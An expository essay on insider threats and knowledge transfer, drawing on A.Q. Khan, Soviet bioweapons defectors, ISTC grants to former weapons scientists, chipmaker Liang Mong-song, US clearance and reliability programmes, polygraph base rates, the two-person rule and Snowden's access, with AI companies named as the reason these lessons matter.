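Khan later said in a television interview, quoted in Aftergood's *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (2009), that Pakistan first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands. By his account, the country reached 90% enrichment in early 1983, and in December 1984 he told the president that a weapon could be detonated at a week's notice. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 2001) reports that US intelligence dated Pakistan's first highly enriched uranium to 1986. Producing weapon-grade uranium took Khan about seven years by his account and at least ten by the US estimate. Khan's dates may be too early because he liked to boast, and the US date may be too late because intelligence agencies were observing a secret plant from outside.

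Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered an explanation for delays like this in their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* recounts, they distinguished tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files. They argued that weapons design depends on both. Weapons designers told them in interviews that computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion. Judging how far to trust a program took years of practice with experienced colleagues and real tests.

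MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing and testing them, and the designers died without training successors, much of the skill would disappear. A later generation could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent a good deal of the work.

They also argued that if written knowledge were enough, countries that came later should have developed the bomb much faster than the United States, which took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to its first test. Britain took more than five years after deciding to build one in 1947, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

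Pakistan's case provides little evidence about bomb design, because the country had help. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a US think tank, notes that China gave Pakistan a bomb design, assistance with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Centrifuges are a better test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, although that argument was about weapons design.

The best evidence for their view is that Khan kept seeking parts and advice after he had the drawings. Around the end of 1975 he asked a Dutch company to make tubes for the bellows, a flexible part that stops long centrifuges from breaking as they gain speed. Making one requires thinning a section of tube and then forming an inward bulge in it, which Albright says even the most capable machinists often got wrong. Once back in Pakistan, Khan asked Veerman for the home address of a colleague, an expert in mass-producing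 centrifuge parts, and he was still sending Veerman technical questions in 1977. Someone who could build the machines from documents alone would not have needed to take those risks. The plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, had serious problems starting up when it opened.

The length of the delay is much weaker evidence. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs for a bomb besides skill, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and an institution able to manage a huge construction project. Any of these can delay a bomb, as the shortage of uranium did in the Soviet Union. Khan saved time by ordering equipment, making prototypes, setting up a pilot plant and drawing up the blueprints for Kahuta simultaneously, as he recalled in Arab News' *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*. Seven years may be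 fast for a factory of that kind, however much its builders knew.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, disputes how much a thief like Khan adds. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or restricted materials. If he is right, competent engineers can work out the necessary tricks themselves, and Khan helped Pakistan less than his reputation suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people could reinvent lost skills, so they and Kemp disagree mostly about how long it takes. Kemp's argument is strongest for simple machines, and those Khan copied were more complicated.

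Urenco had itself gained from know-how that one man brought across a border. Soviet forces captured the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe at the end of the Second World War and made him work on their centrifuges until 1953. He returned to the West in 1956 and shared what he remembered, including the Russian idea for the bellows. European centrifuge projects had been faltering, and Albright credits Zippe's knowledge with huge strides.

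Khan later turned his buying network into a selling one. He supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea and offered it to Iraq. The operation collapsed in 2003, and in 2004 he admitted leaking secrets to the three buyers. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* describes two centrifuge models, one with an aluminium rotor and one with a steel rotor, and says Iran received parts for roughly 500 of the aluminium model.

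Khan's customers had designs similar to Pakistan's, but he did not run their plants. Iran got its first drawings in 1987 and enriched its first uranium, in small tests, no earlier than 1999. Libya began receiving machines in 1997 and had apparently enriched nothing when it gave up its programme at the end of 2003. Pakistan had taken only two and a half years. Khan's presence is one likely reason, but Pakistan also had a government that treated the bomb as a matter of survival, and it could buy equipment in Europe before suppliers and customs officers knew what to look for.

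### Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek expose a secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and a germ weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from the outside, so Western governments suspected violations but had little proof.

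In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain during a business trip. He ran an institute in Leningrad, one of the four main research centres of Biopreparat, a network of laboratories posing as a commercial organisation. His Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, says he described several thousand scientists and technicians developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. He told The Spectator (1993) that he had left out of "disgust" with the work and because he wanted to help stop it.

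The American president and the British prime minister raised Pasechnik's information with the Soviet leadership, and Western inspectors visited some of the sites in 1991. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the weapons programme had existed and banned further work. The Soviet Union had collapsed four months earlier, so it is hard to know how much Pasechnik's information contributed to the admission and the ban. The Spectator reported signs that scientists and officers were ignoring the ban.

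Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States later in 1992. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, he had been an army colonel and had run one of the largest production plants before becoming Biopreparat's deputy director. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of what the organisation did. Chas (2022) credits the two men with revealing that the Soviet military had mass-produced virulent smallpox as a weapon.

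A second witness was important because a defector depends on his hosts and has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Pasechnik knew about research, while Alibek knew about production and management, and their accounts supported each other on the main points. Specialists have doubted some of Alibek's later claims, including one that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with Ebola.

Moscow could fairly call both men defectors. They were also close to being whistleblowers, because they disclosed a treaty violation to governments that could act on it, and no Soviet authority would have listened to them. Controls strict enough to stop them from leaving would have kept the programme secret for longer.

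### Grants for weapons scientists who stayed

After 1991, Western governments worried that former Soviet weapons scientists might leave for other reasons. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes plummeting salaries, little money for research and few young people entering science, just as Russians became free to emigrate. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, some nuclear scientists travelled to Moscow to protest, and institute directors reported critical shortages of medical supplies. American officials assumed that a desperate weapons scientist was likely to sell what he knew.

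The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by setting up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994 and had a sister centre in Kyiv. Teams of former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the foreign governments chose which to fund. The ISTC paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not keep the money, and the payments were tax-free. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises the US Congress, described the purpose as giving scientists grants "so that they will not sell their knowledge".

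The recipients generally stayed at their old institutes and worked on the projects part-time, so a grant did not control what else they did. They could also pass on their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutes were increasingly training foreign specialists in weapons-related subjects. In 1998 the Russian government shut a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

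Even a single suspected case can be hard to judge. Vyacheslav Danilenko spent three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute and later worked in Iran. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with weapons. His speciality was making tiny diamonds with explosives, a real civilian technique that also involves precisely timed detonations, which a bomb designer needs to understand.

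*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) is the most direct attempt to measure the risk. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and about 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq, then under Saddam Hussein. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but grants from Russian sources made no such difference. Ball and Gerber concluded that the Western programmes worked and that governments should not hurry to end them.

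The 20% figure covers scientists who said they would consider a job, which is far from taking one, and few of them would ever have received an offer. But some others who would have gone may not have admitted it to an interviewer.

The finding about grants is more useful, but it does not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Russian grants made no difference, which suggests that money alone wasn't decisive. Perhaps Western grants were larger or came with contacts that scientists valued. But the result would look the same if Western funders had picked more loyal scientists, who already had foreign colleagues and good prospects at home and were never tempted by Pyongyang.

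In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined who was being paid under Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, a programme similar to the ISTC. The Energy Department had started it in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work and eventually private jobs.

The Energy Department claimed to have engaged more than 16,770 scientists. The auditors reviewed 97 projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 participants did not claim any weapons experience. Of all the participants, 972, or 15%, were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so American money was helping weapons institutes renew their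 staff. The department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term jobs, but it did not check the figures that companies and institutes reported.

Congress had given the programme $28 million for 2007. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that some Russian officials thought the programme was no longer necessary because Russia's economy had recovered. The Energy Department accepted several of the GAO's recommendations, including better records of each scientist's background. *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* (Arnaudo) explains that some members of Congress feared the payments might be indirectly helping Iran, because some of the institutes receiving money also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building there.

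Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) and did so in 2015. No large exodus of weapons scientists to hostile states has come to light. ISTC grants may have helped keep scientists from leaving, but so may patriotism, family ties and the Russian security services, and there is no way to tell how many would have left without the grants.

### Liang Mong-song at TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

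Liang Mong-song moved between chipmakers rather than weapons programs, and no court established that he spied for a state. He worked for nearly two decades at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules* describes him as a key figure in TSMC's development of the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin to control the current better. He left in 2009, after TSMC passed him over for a promotion that would have put him in charge of all its research and development.

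Liang's contract with TSMC barred him from joining a competitor for two years. He taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung, TSMC's rival. He joined Samsung in July 2011, after the ban had expired, and TSMC sued him.

The trial court refused to bar Liang from working for Samsung, but in May 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court overruled it and barred him from working there in any capacity until the end of 2015. The Taiwanese business magazine CommonWealth Magazine called the decision groundbreaking because no Taiwanese court had ever blocked a senior executive from joining a competitor after a non-compete period expired. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015. The ruling also prohibited Liang from disclosing TSMC's trade secrets or any information about its research staff, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets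 to Samsung* (2015). Liang knew which of TSMC's engineers were worth hiring, and TSMC wanted to stop a rival from using that knowledge to decide whom to approach, as AI companies now do with each other's researchers.

The ruling came too late to change much. Only four months of the ban remained, and Liang had been at Samsung for four years. Samsung had started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips with FinFETs early in 2015, a few months before TSMC had its equivalent 16-nanometre process in full production. (These numbers are names for generations of chip technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation.)

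It is unclear how much of Samsung's success was due to Liang. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports that the Supreme Court saw evidence that the two companies' chips had grown more alike with each generation, from 65 nanometres down to 14 and 16, until they were extremely similar. CommonWealth Magazine considered him a big reason Samsung won the race. The growing resemblance fits with a transfer of secrets, but there are other possible causes. The companies bought machines from the same few suppliers, could take apart each other's products, and were both trying to satisfy Apple. Samsung also had its own FinFET research and had worked for years with IBM on manufacturing processes. The comparison began at 65 nanometres, a generation in production well before Liang left TSMC, so some of the convergence may have started without him.

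The headlines about theft were also stronger than the court's remedy justified. The case was civil, and the judges acted because they feared for TSMC's secrets. When the ruling came out, CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* still described the leak to Samsung as alleged.

In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* recounts that TSMC sued SMIC in 2006 for "massive corporate espionage" and alleged that it had copied stolen documents down to the typing errors. The companies settled during the trial in 2009. Whatever SMIC had obtained by then was not enough for it to catch up with TSMC. When Liang arrived, SMIC was still having trouble with 28-nanometre chips, which TSMC had been selling since 2011.

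SMIC improved quickly under Liang and was producing 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019. In December 2020 he tried to resign because the board had appointed another TSMC veteran, Chiang Shang-yi, as vice-chairman without consulting him. In his resignation letter, which Chinese media published, he said he had taken SMIC through five generations, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in just over a thousand days, and that this normally takes at least ten years. He was arguing for his own importance, but SMIC's board evidently agreed with him, since it kept him on and gave him a flat worth more than $3 million.

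The same letter credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers, many of whom had been there before him. He could not have brought the 7-nanometre process from TSMC, because TSMC developed it years after he left. He could bring experience of getting a new process to work, including which experiments to run first and when to abandon one. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine and said it looked like a close copy of TSMC's design. The resemblance points to reverse engineering or more recent recruits from TSMC, as well as to Liang.

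TSMC kept its lead after Liang left, so his departure seems to have helped its rivals more than it hurt TSMC's own research. The company still worries about losing senior people. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president, over his move to Intel and said he had very probably leaked trade secrets.

Equipment limited what Liang could do at SMIC. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which are made only by the Dutch company ASML. SMIC had ordered one, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. Liang's engineers made their 7-nanometre chips with older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. TSMC first made 7-nanometre chips the same way but switched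 to the new machines for later generations, an option SMIC did not have.

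## How nuclear and intelligence agencies screen their staff

A. Q. Khan's employer won Dutch officials' approval for him by describing a job that he soon stopped doing, and nobody reviewed that approval until he was under suspicion. American agencies now check people's history, loyalties and reliability before giving them access to nuclear weapons or intelligence secrets, and keep checking for as long as they have that access. No AI company has comparable experience, so the agencies' record is a useful guide to what vetting can do.

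### Clearances and reliability programmes

A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information up to a certain level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), lists three requirements for access. First, an official must decide, after a background investigation, that the applicant can be trusted. Second, the applicant must sign a binding agreement not to disclose secrets. Third, whoever holds a particular secret must agree that the applicant needs it for their work, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

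Investigators ask about debts, drugs, arrests and foreign contacts. Agencies once waited five or ten years before investigating someone again, but they now also run automated checks of criminal and financial records. These checks would not reveal a love affair, which clearance holders have to report themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, started an affair with a Chinese graduate student after meeting her in 2011. He reported the contact, but under a masculine version of her name, and later gave her classified information about nuclear war plans.

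The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) adds checks for soldiers, civilians and contractors who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Its manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), divides these jobs into two classes. Missile crews hold "critical" positions because they have access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it. They need Top Secret eligibility. Crane operators who move weapons hold "controlled" positions and need only Secret eligibility.

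A certifying official, normally the unit's commander, interviews each candidate, reads their personnel file and hears from a doctor who has reviewed their medical records. Candidates take drug tests and give officials access to records of their finances, mental health and dealings with the police. Once in the job, they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The standards also apply off duty, as Colón-Francia and Fortner note in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (2014).

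A commander who doubts someone's reliability can suspend them for three months at a time, up to a year, without starting removal proceedings. Permanent removal, called decertification, requires written reasons within 15 working days and a review by a second official. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the person stays off nuclear duties during the review. The military can reinstate someone it removed for drinking, but only after treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

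Between 1975 and 1990 the PRP removed roughly 2.5% to 5% of its certified staff each year. Those figures are old, and they do not measure how many people were security threats, because the programme also removes people who are ill or drink too much.

The Energy Department, which builds the weapons, runs a similar Human Reliability Program (HRP) with a stricter timetable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires staff to hold a "Q" clearance, the department's equivalent of Top Secret, and to be recertified every year. Recertification requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a check of the person's security file. Staff also take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, they take a psychological test every third year. Anyone who has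 used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible, and officials must resolve any doubt against the person.

The HRP also limits how many people it covers. Before adding a job to the programme, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. An agency needs to know less about a person who cannot do much damage alone. The PRP applies similar reasoning to the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive act. Officials may not pair two people who both have only interim certification.

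### The polygraph and the problem of rare spies

Some people in both programmes also take polygraph tests. A machine records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses these to infer whether the person is lying. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined a workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

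The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. If the threshold is low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, about 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees (1,598 people) also fail, so only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail, or about 0.5%, are spies. With a much higher threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The test then classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, compared with 99.9% if everyone passed without a test.

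Because spies are rare, any other imperfect test would have the same problem, including software that flags unusual behaviour on a network. A laboratory with 1,000 staff and one spy would have to put about 160 loyal people under suspicion to have an 80% chance of catching the spy.

This would matter less if a second, more accurate test could quickly clear the innocent, as often happens in medicine, but the council found no such test to follow a polygraph. It recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for dismissal.

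The National Research Council's evidence that polygraphs are even moderately accurate comes from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, rather than staff screening. Whether someone took a file yesterday is a much clearer question than whether they have ever revealed a secret. The council concluded that the evidence as a whole was "scanty and scientifically weak".

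Trained spies may also be able to beat a polygraph. Cuban intelligence gave practice tests to Ana Montes, who became the leading Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years.

Polygraphs can still be useful, because people who believe in them may confess or decide not to apply. But officials who believe in them may relax other precautions. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

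### PERSEREC's database of American spies

PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage since 1947. It contained 209 people when Herbig analysed it, including some who fled or died before trial. Most had passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to, but the database also covers leakers and people who broke export laws.

Money was the most common motive. Of the 67 people who started spying since 1990, 37 (55%) had money among their motives, down from 78% of those who started in the 1980s. Herbig's summary gives 28% for the recent group because it counts money as a share of all the motives recorded, and most of these people had more than one. Divided loyalties were a motive for 45% of the recent group, and resentment, usually about work, for 30%. Blackmail and other coercion were rare. Only five of the 209 people spied mainly because someone forced them to, and all five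 started before 1980.

Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87. Foreign intelligence services recruited about two-thirds of the recruits, and friends or relatives recruited the others.

The database partly shows whether people turn before or after vetting. Herbig counts 186 people who committed "classic" espionage, which means passing national defence secrets to a foreign government. Of these, 134 (72%) held a clearance when they started. Another ten drew on a clearance they no longer had, and 20 relied on an accomplice's access. Most of the 134 were presumably loyal when they got their clearances, but someone can intend to spy from the start. Cuba recruited Montes, for example, while she was a graduate student, before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency.

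Entry checks sometimes stop such people. Glenn Shriver, an American graduate living in Shanghai, answered an advertisement in 2004 for people to write political papers. His clients were Chinese intelligence officers, who paid him $70,000 while he tried to get a government job with access to secrets. He applied to the CIA in 2007 and lied about his contacts. The authorities arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any classified documents.

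Recruiters now make similar offers through fake companies online. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized 13 web addresses belonging to sham consulting firms and similar organisations, the earliest dating from November 2023. The operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to advertise jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork and other hiring sites. They paid well for research reports, pressed the writers for "insider" information and used cryptocurrency to hide the source of the money. They also approached former clearance holders, who may still remember secrets but no longer have an employer checking on them. The FBI blamed Chinese intelligence, but the operators denied that any government was involved.

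The database covers only caught spies, so it cannot show how common spying is or how many would-be spies vetting has deterred. It also has no loyal employees for comparison, which researchers would need to measure how well debts or resentment predict spying. Volunteers may be overrepresented because many approach foreign embassies, and the FBI watches the ones they are likely to choose.

The decline in long spying careers is also less reassuring than it looks, because the data end in 2015. Only 18% of those who started since 1990 spied for five years or more, compared with 37% of those who started before 1980, which Herbig calls "heartening". But someone who began in 2005 and escaped notice for twenty years would be missing from the data, which makes recent spying careers look shorter than they are. Marta Velazquez, the fellow student who recruited Montes, became publicly known as a spy only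 in 2013, thirty years after Cuba had recruited her.

### When colleagues see the warning signs

Most spies in the database had already passed a background check, so agencies depend heavily on colleagues and supervisors to notice later changes. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons for nuclear managers from failures in many kinds of organisation. One is that people often see warning signs and do nothing.

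Their main example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. An FBI-led task force in San Diego also had his emails to a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Hasan's superiors at the Walter Reed medical centre knew he would soon move to Fort Hood, where others would be responsible for him. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for political statements would look discriminatory. They gave him positive evaluations, and the army kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved. A task force official in Washington read the evaluations, spoke to none of his colleagues and decided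 the emails were research. The San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his later messages.

Requiring staff to report their colleagues, as the PRP and HRP do, would not have solved this, because Hasan's superiors already knew about his views. They needed a quick way to act and less reason to transfer him to another post. Sharif Mobley worked as a labourer at five American nuclear plants before Yemen arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. At the plants, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked about a coming holy war. Workers were required to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him.

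Several of Bunn and Sagan's other lessons are about managers who trust their staff or their defences too much. Organisations that select people carefully tend to assume that betrayal happens elsewhere and that background checks will prevent it. Insiders can also study the defences. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation, and avoided job moves that would have required him to take a polygraph.

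Bunn and Sagan advise managers not to depend on a single safeguard or assume that insiders always act alone. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland needed two managers to open it, so in 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million.

Staff also ignore rules that get in their way. Bunn visited a Russian institute with two radiation detectors outside its store of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive one, so staff turned it off that day, and an insider planning a theft would have known when it was off. Bunn and Sagan recommend scrapping pointless rules and dealing with employees' grievances before they escalate. They also want managers to plan for people who cause harm unintentionally and for thefts that succeed despite precautions.

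### Discrimination, lost recruits and hidden illness

The officers who worried about discriminating against Hasan made a disastrous decision, but authorities have also treated innocent or minor conduct as espionage. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with stealing nuclear weapon designs to share with China. Lee said he had taken classified files home as a backup. The government never proved the spying allegation, and the judge apologised to Lee for his treatment.

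The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, targeted economic espionage and trade secret theft on China's behalf. Prosecutors also charged academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or appointments, and several of those cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. MIT Technology Review, which Chen's university owns, counted 77 cases under the initiative by late 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, although many cases were still pending.

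Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said that prosecutors had acted on genuine national security concerns, but accepted that the label had created a perception of bias. The initiative won some serious cases, including the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology. Its defenders also argue that Beijing deliberately recruits people of Chinese descent, so even fair investigations could lead to a disproportionate number of them being charged. The ancestry figures therefore cannot establish whether prosecutors were biased. The collapsed cases are better evidence against the initiative, because they suggest that an undisclosed link to China was a poor sign of spying.

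Screening by birthplace has the same weakness as the polygraph. Secrecy News' *The Changing Face*, an article about PERSEREC's 2008 study, reports that 65% of American spies were born in the United States. If the same share held for the ten spies in the polygraph example, and 500 of the 10,000 employees were born abroad, three or four of the spies would be among those 500. Dismissing all 500 would remove about 496 loyal people and leave six or seven spies in place.

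Bunn and Sagan describe a counterexample. In 1984, after Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because the move would damage her reputation as a secular leader, and two of the guards killed her. The officials were right about the danger, but they were responding to a specific threat and proposed moving the guards, not dismissing them. The case supports limiting access in an emergency more than it supports excluding a group from employment.

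Strict vetting also makes agencies lose good staff. The National Research Council warned that they could lose skilled people who wrongly failed a polygraph or feared that they might. It also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the responses examiners expect from liars, so agencies may lose more people from these groups. Britain avoided such losses during the war by vetting more leniently, but this also let in the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

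The medical rules may encourage people to hide illness. HRP staff must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. A depressed technician who values her job could reasonably decide not to see a doctor, which would leave her ill and unmonitored. Such people are hard to count because those who successfully hide an illness leave no record of it.

The PRP has a partial remedy for victims of sexual assault who choose to report it confidentially. If the assault affects their work, a doctor can tell the commander to suspend them from nuclear duties without saying why. Extending this arrangement to depression might persuade more people to seek treatment, but commanders would then know less about the people whose reliability they certify.

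## Edward Snowden, Peter Williams and the two-person rule

Background checks cannot show what someone will decide to do years later, so some agencies also limit what one person can do alone. The American military does this for nuclear weapons with the two-person rule. In 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, promised to apply the rule to computers after a contractor, Edward Snowden, fled abroad with a very large number of secret files.

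### How the rule works with nuclear weapons

Launching a missile from an American silo takes two keys. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within a short time. The rule also covers routine maintenance and transport, and the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives detailed instructions for these. Commanders mark "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components, and at least two authorised people must be present for any task there.

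Both people need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, and both must know the task well enough to spot a wrong act promptly. Without that knowledge, a guard could watch a technician sabotage a warhead without realizing it. Each must also stop and report any wrong act.

A violation occurs whenever a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. Someone may use a lavatory inside the zone only if it gives no access to the weapon. The person who controls entry to the zone cannot count as the second member of a team inside it. Teams may break the rule in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon, but not during an exercise.

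A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone might set one off without authorisation.

The Air Force also puts seals on some switches and covers so that inspectors can later see whether anyone has opened them. Only a two-person team may install a seal, and the people who keep the stock of seals may not install them. A watching partner is better protection than a seal, though. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common use, in which testers defeated every one, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that normal inspections would catch.

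### Collusion and partners who don't look

The rule fails if both people are disloyal. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees who are each 98% likely to stay honest, the chance that at least one turns is about 64%, and the chance that at least two turn is about 26% (1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49). If each employee is 99.9% reliable, requiring two people cuts the risk from about 5% to about 0.1%. The two-person rule reduces risk by a larger proportion when staff are already very trustworthy, so it cannot replace vetting.

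These figures assume that two disloyal employees would find each other, which overstates the risk because anyone who sounds out a colleague may be reported. They also assume that people turn independently, which understates it. Friends and relatives recruit each other, and criminals can coerce two people at once, as they did with the bank managers in Northern Ireland. Choosing partners at random can make collusion harder. If 98% of employees are loyal, both members of a random pair would be disloyal only once in 2,500 pairings.

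Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts covering most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a threat from several insiders as highly credible, although most gave that rating to a threat from a single insider.

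An honest partner who approves without looking gives no more protection than a disloyal one. Boredom is one reason people stop looking. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards seem to have grown tired of checking. Guards inside one building heard the protesters hammering on its wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

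The same thing can easily happen with computers, where the second person often sees only a request on a screen. Someone who has approved a hundred legitimate requests from a colleague has little reason to study the next one. Refusing it delays the colleague's work and may start an argument.

### What Snowden could reach

The most detailed official account of Snowden is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). It is hostile to him, and the government blacked out much of it before publication. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or anyone who might testify at his trial. They got his colleagues' views from officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues.

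From March 2012 Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii for Dell, an agency contractor. He was a system administrator, so he kept computers and networks running and had wider access than ordinary users. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the NSA's systems raised no alarm when he began copying files in bulk. He also searched other employees' personal network drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials, which he used to open files his own account could not reach. According to the committee, none of this required advanced computer skills.

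Another administrator noticed how much storage space Snowden was using and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and apparently nobody pursued it further. One of the colleagues who had shared credentials later lost their clearance and resigned.

Vetting had not helped either. Snowden passed a polygraph in 2012, after an inconclusive first attempt. His background reinvestigation in 2011 found nothing negative, but the investigators never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA, who had found him difficult and counselled him repeatedly. They found no character references beyond the two people he had named, his mother and his girlfriend.

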